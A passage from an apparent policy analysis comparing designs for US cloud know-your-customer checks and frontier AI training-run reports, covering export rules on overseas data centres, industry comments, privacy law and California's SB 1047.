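The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were also approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but rental prices move for many reasons. American cloud companies might gain, since they are exempt from the licence for shipments to the five named countries. That would weaken one of Egan and Heim's objections, though Nvidia could still lose sales.

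Governments have been cautious. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did "not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone.

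### What the United States could see before

The remaining objection is that refusing access leaves the United States unable to see Chinese training. A developer that rents from a cloud company leaves contracts and bills with someone outside China. If it moves to its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, perhaps with Chinese chips, those records stay in China. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that exported chips, once combined into a cluster in China, would be "beyond US awareness and control", and chips made in China would be at least as hard to watch.

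Officials have probably lost little information so far, because they never received it regularly. The data centres in Malaysia and Singapore knew what their tenants were renting, but no American rule made them report it. CNAS found that even American cloud companies had only informal knowledge, which they did not have to share. Intelligence agencies may have learned more, but nobody outside them can say how much. The government also learns a good deal from the models themselves. Z.ai published the number of tokens it used to train GLM-5, and British and American institutes tested GLM-5.2 after its release. But these sources cannot give officials advance notice.

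Refusing access matters more because it gives up monitoring that the government could have built. Foreign data centres depend on American chips, so Washington could have made regular reports on large Chinese tenants a condition of supply. It could still do so through licences. An application to the bureau normally names the end user and the intended use, and the bureau can attach conditions to its approval, such as quarterly reports of total chip-hours. The bureau may end up knowing more about Chinese training abroad than it did before November if it approves a reasonable number of applications, but if it refuses nearly all of them, it will learn about the first attempt and little afterwards.

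Refusing access also gives customers a reason to hide who they are. A Chinese developer that can be denied chips because of its nationality may rent them through a Singapore company with undisclosed owners or split its orders among several cloud providers. Officials would then be looking for Chinese frontier developers much as they look for hackers, through records that the customer has tried to falsify.

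## One rule or two: combining and separating the purposes

The November rule gives Chinese developers a reason to hide who they are. In 2024, critics of the cloud proposal worried that legitimate developers might leave American providers because Commerce had added reports on AI training to a scheme for catching hackers. Many of these critics wanted two separate rules. They had the stronger argument, although both rules would need reliable records of who the largest customers are.

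The proposal drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump, compared with 21 for the 2021 notice. On the day the comment period closed, Allison and Triolo (2024) argued in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that Commerce was trying to solve three problems at once: stopping hackers from renting American servers, stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, and addressing the wider dangers of advanced AI.

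### CSET's argument for checking identities first

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepted Commerce's reasons for the identity checks but found no comparable explanation for the training reports. Commerce had not explained why watching a large model's training mattered more than watching its use, although much of the harm depends on how people use it. A hacker could also skip training and run an existing open model, as criminals had already done with Meta's Llama 2.

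They wanted Commerce to name any dangers other than hacking that it was worried about. Companies could then match their checks to the threat, and allied governments would have a reason to adopt similar rules.

Their advice amounted to a sequence:

1. Finish the identity checks, and keep revising them with providers so that they work at a reasonable cost.
2. Build an online portal for the providers' filings, which could later take training reports as well.
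3. Persuade allies to adopt matching requirements.
4. Only then make American providers report training runs, with a compute threshold that officials adjust over time.

Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted to wait because allies would probably object if American cloud companies told Washington about allied developers' models. Those developers could move to non-American clouds, and then American providers would lose business and US officials would have less information.

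They called a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option, because the alternative looked unworkable. By their reading, any model that can write code is "potentially capable" of helping hackers, which covers most recent language models. A developer may also train a model several times, with each round above the threshold, and find dangerous abilities only in the last version, or sometimes only after release.

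The 2025 attacks later supported their point about existing models, since the hackers used AI that other people had trained. Their proposed alternative, that Commerce look for dual-use models running on rented servers if technically feasible, is weaker. A provider can often tell from power measurements that a customer is running a model, but not whether the model is answering shoppers' questions or writing malicious code.

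The argument for waiting is also somewhat weaker. The European Union has since introduced its own reporting duty, which developers cannot avoid by switching cloud providers.

### Supporters and cloud companies

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted stronger rules. In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), it complained that Commerce would mostly examine written procedures and seldom check whether providers followed them. It proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year to show how it had treated customers.

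Checking a random sample of accounts would expose careless providers but few hackers. If one account in 10,000 belonged to a hacker, a sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. Sampling suits the identity checks, which cover huge numbers of customers, but frontier training involves so few customers that Commerce could review every case.

The group also wanted reports on foreign customers whose use of the cloud could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that Commerce could rely on a different national emergency, which President Clinton declared in 1994 over the spread of such weapons. That would give the reports a legal basis closer to their purpose, and Commerce would no longer have to present every dangerous model as a hacking tool.

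Large cloud companies supported the idea of know-your-customer requirements more than they supported the proposed rule. Microsoft's Fred Humphries welcomed such requirements for AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *US Wants Cloud Giants To Snitch On Foreign Clients*. Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024) reports that the company asked Commerce in April 2024 to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Amazon Web Services raised security problems with the proposal, according to Friedman's *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (2024).

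The most detailed industry plan came from BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. It agreed that customer checks could be important in showing the government who was developing the most capable models. It recommended separate rules for the two executive orders and a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Foreign customers would report to the US government themselves, and the cloud company would only confirm that they had done so.

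Other trade groups were more hostile. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) predicted that the AI reports would damage public trust in the major cloud providers the association represents. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) objected to handling "disparate issues under a single regime" and wanted a new proceeding for AI training. It noted that officials and industry had studied the identity checks for years but had given the training reports no comparable attention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for separate rules.

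These groups had an obvious interest in fewer duties for their members, and BSA's plan would move most of the work to the customer. But CSET, which sells no cloud services, also wanted to separate the identity checks from the training reports.

### A privacy law that treats the halves differently

BSA raised a legal problem that gives Commerce a practical reason to separate the two purposes. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. Investigators need a warrant for the content of communications, a court order for other records, and a subpoena for basic details such as a name, address or means of payment.

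The identity checks largely fit this system, because the provider collects a customer's details and discloses them only when investigators present a subpoena or court order. The training reports do not fit it, because the provider would have to send Commerce the customer's name, payment details, IP addresses and training plans without either. BSA thought none of the law's exceptions appeared to cover such reports.

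The law restricts what a provider can disclose, but one exception is customer consent. A provider could perhaps write consent into its contracts, but a developer that did not want the US government to see its plans could refuse to sign. BSA's self-reporting plan avoids this problem because the law does not restrict what customers say about themselves.

Privacy law could also complicate the identity checks. CTA argued that the government may need a court order to make a provider log the IP addresses a customer connects from.

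### What the two duties need to share

A single rule has some advantages. The training reports cover only foreign customers, so a provider must identify a customer before it knows whether it has to report. A foreign reseller could accept both duties in one contract. A single regulator could also notice that a company asking for 20,000 chips has the same address as an account that another provider closed for hacking.

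Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted part of this reasoning. They described customer identification as a first step towards both aims and expected one portal to serve both. But the identity checks can work without the training reports, so Commerce does not need to decide how to measure a model before starting the checks. Two rules can also share definitions, a portal and reseller contracts while keeping separate thresholds and deadlines.

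Some of the differences are hard to accommodate in one rule. Providers would identify enormous numbers of small customers to support a few later investigations, while a training report concerns perhaps a dozen companies and loses much of its value within weeks. The information is also sensitive for different reasons. A leaked identity file could expose a dissident, while competitors could learn from a leaked training report when a new model is coming.

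Separate rules would also protect the customer checks and the training reports from each other's legal troubles. Trump's revocation of Biden's order undercut only the training reports, yet Commerce has finished neither part. Separation might have saved the checks, but probably not by itself, because Commerce had already gone more than two and a half years without proposing them before Biden added AI.

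SIIA (2024), another software trade association, warned in comments on chip export controls that developers ordinarily have legitimate reasons to keep details of their models from a cloud company. It expected customers to go abroad if the government demanded those details from the provider. Fortune (2024) reported that American providers were worried about restrictions that allied countries did not match.

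Allison and Triolo found early signs of distrust in Europe, where a group of French AI experts had warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' development. The warning is evidence of suspicion, but it doesn't show that customers were leaving. It also suggests that having two rules would only partly solve the problem. A developer may dislike being treated as a possible hacker, but it probably cares more about who reads its plans, and a separate rule could still give the US government access to them.

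Allison and Triolo therefore preferred a system in which developers report to their own governments, which share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would confirm that the developer had filed its report. This would reassure a French laboratory, but it depends on the home government's willingness to share, so the United States would learn little about Chinese developers.

A joint letter from several trade associations, published by CCIA (2024), suggested almost the opposite, with reports only on customers from "countries of concern". The two ideas fit together well, because allied developers could report at home while American providers reported customers from countries outside the arrangement. Providers would still need working identity checks to find the Chinese company behind a Singapore address.

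### Light checks for everyone, full checks for a few

A layered design would apply different checks according to how much computing power a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested the basic idea in 2023, and BSA's self-reporting plan supplies a way to handle the reports. Combined, they could work like this:

- **Every customer, American or foreign:** the provider records a name, a means of payment and contact details, looks for mismatches and watches for signs of abuse. It keeps the records until investigators bring legal process.
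- **Every customer above a compute threshold:** the provider also verifies the beneficial owners and asks what the computing power is for. The customer reports its training run to the government, and the provider confirms that it has filed.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or about 7 million H100-hours. A customer with 5,000 chips would reach half of that in 29 days, 80 percent in 47 and all of it in 58. A provider that sent warnings at 50 and 80 percent would have time for a thorough check. A customer with 50,000 chips would cross the threshold on the sixth day, so the provider would need to check that customer before signing the contract. A developer that split its work among several providers would face only the light checks at each one, unless the providers pooled their records.

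Even at the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's top figure of $4,500 each, full checks on 1,000 large customers would cost only $4.5 million.

This design handles nationality better than the proposed rule, because a hacker gains nothing by posing as an American. But it would apply to purely American dealings, which Commerce's emergency powers do not cover, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. A narrow bill would be easier to pass than the much wider package in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), which combines know-your-customer requirements with data portability and restrictions on foreign ownership.

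### California's duty on cluster operators

California came close to adopting a rule meant only to provide visibility into frontier AI training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would mainly have regulated AI developers, but section 22604 would also have imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. Those duties would have applied whenever a customer, American or foreign, used enough computing power to train a "covered model".

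Until 2027, a covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, also counted.

The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment whenever the customer came back for another run of that size. It would have had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

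The most unusual requirement was that operators be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. Commerce's proposal contains nothing similar. But the cluster section did not specify when an operator must use this power, so a customer could have continued a worrying run until the operator decided to act or a court intervened.

The definitions left large gaps. A cluster counted only if it met the minimum speed in Biden's interim test, so a provider with 50,000 H100s could have hosted a run of 10²⁶ operations without identifying anyone. The cost test would also have weakened the rule as computing became cheaper. At $1.40 per H100-hour, the 70 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations cost $98 million, just below the limit.

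Operators also would not have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, and they could have let a company give corporate contact details instead of naming an individual. The maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000, which is less than 0.04 percent of a $140 million rental contract. Under the federal proposal, the civil penalty on the same contract could have reached $280 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to any compute threshold, but it is a much better argument against relying on the threshold alone than against checking the few customers who exceed it.

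### Four customers under each design

The following cases show how the designs differ in practice.

- **Hackers:** a foreign group rents twenty small servers with stolen American payment cards and uses the cardholders' names.
- **Foreign laboratory:** a well-known Japanese developer rents 50,000 Blackwell chips from an American provider for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 46 days at 40 percent utilisation.
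- **Shell company:** a Singapore company with a hidden owner rents 10,000 Blackwell chips through a foreign reseller and uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days.
- **American laboratory:** a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data centre.

In the table, the combined rule is Commerce's proposal with the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two-rule version keeps the same identity checks but uses BSA's plan for reporting. The layered design has a threshold of 10²⁵ and also applies to resellers.

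| Customer | Combined rule | Two rules | Layered design | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers | Provider checks the claim to be American and may stop there | Same as the combined rule | Provider checks every account for mismatches and abuse | No duty, because the servers are too small |
| Foreign laboratory | Provider identifies the laboratory and reports the run to Commerce | Provider identifies the laboratory, which reports the run itself | Same as two rules, with questions about purpose | Provider identifies the laboratory and can shut it down, but sends no automatic report |
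| Shell company | Reseller checks the owners it is told about; no training report | Same as the combined rule | Reseller checks the declared owners and purpose; the company must report | No duty, because the run is too small |
| American laboratory | No report | No report | No report, unless the law covers in-house computing | No customer to identify, but the developer has safety duties |

None of the designs reliably stops the hackers. The layered one gives the provider the best chance because it does not depend on sorting foreigners from Americans, and the provider may notice that the twenty accounts share an IP address or a pattern of use. If every stolen detail matches, the group still gets its servers, and the records will identify the cardholders instead of the hackers to investigators.

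Shell companies are the hardest case for the identity checks because every design relies at first on the owners the company chooses to name. Under the layered design, the size of a training run provides another clue. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs about 21 million H100-hours, which cost $42 million to $63 million at $2 to $3 an hour. An unknown company with no product should struggle to explain where that money came from. A dishonest reseller could accept a poor explanation, so the American provider would need to see the customer's file for any sublet this large.

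For the Japanese laboratory, the federal designs differ mainly in who discloses the training run. If the laboratory files the report itself, it can avoid giving trade secrets to its cloud provider. The provider should still see how much compute the laboratory declared, so it can compare that figure with the bill. BSA's version requires the provider to confirm only that a notice exists, so a notice with a false number could pass.

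The American laboratory rents no computing power, so only a duty on developers can cover it. SB 1047 would have required the laboratory, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and send the attorney general a redacted safety protocol. California's later law, SB 53, does not require cluster operators to check their customers.
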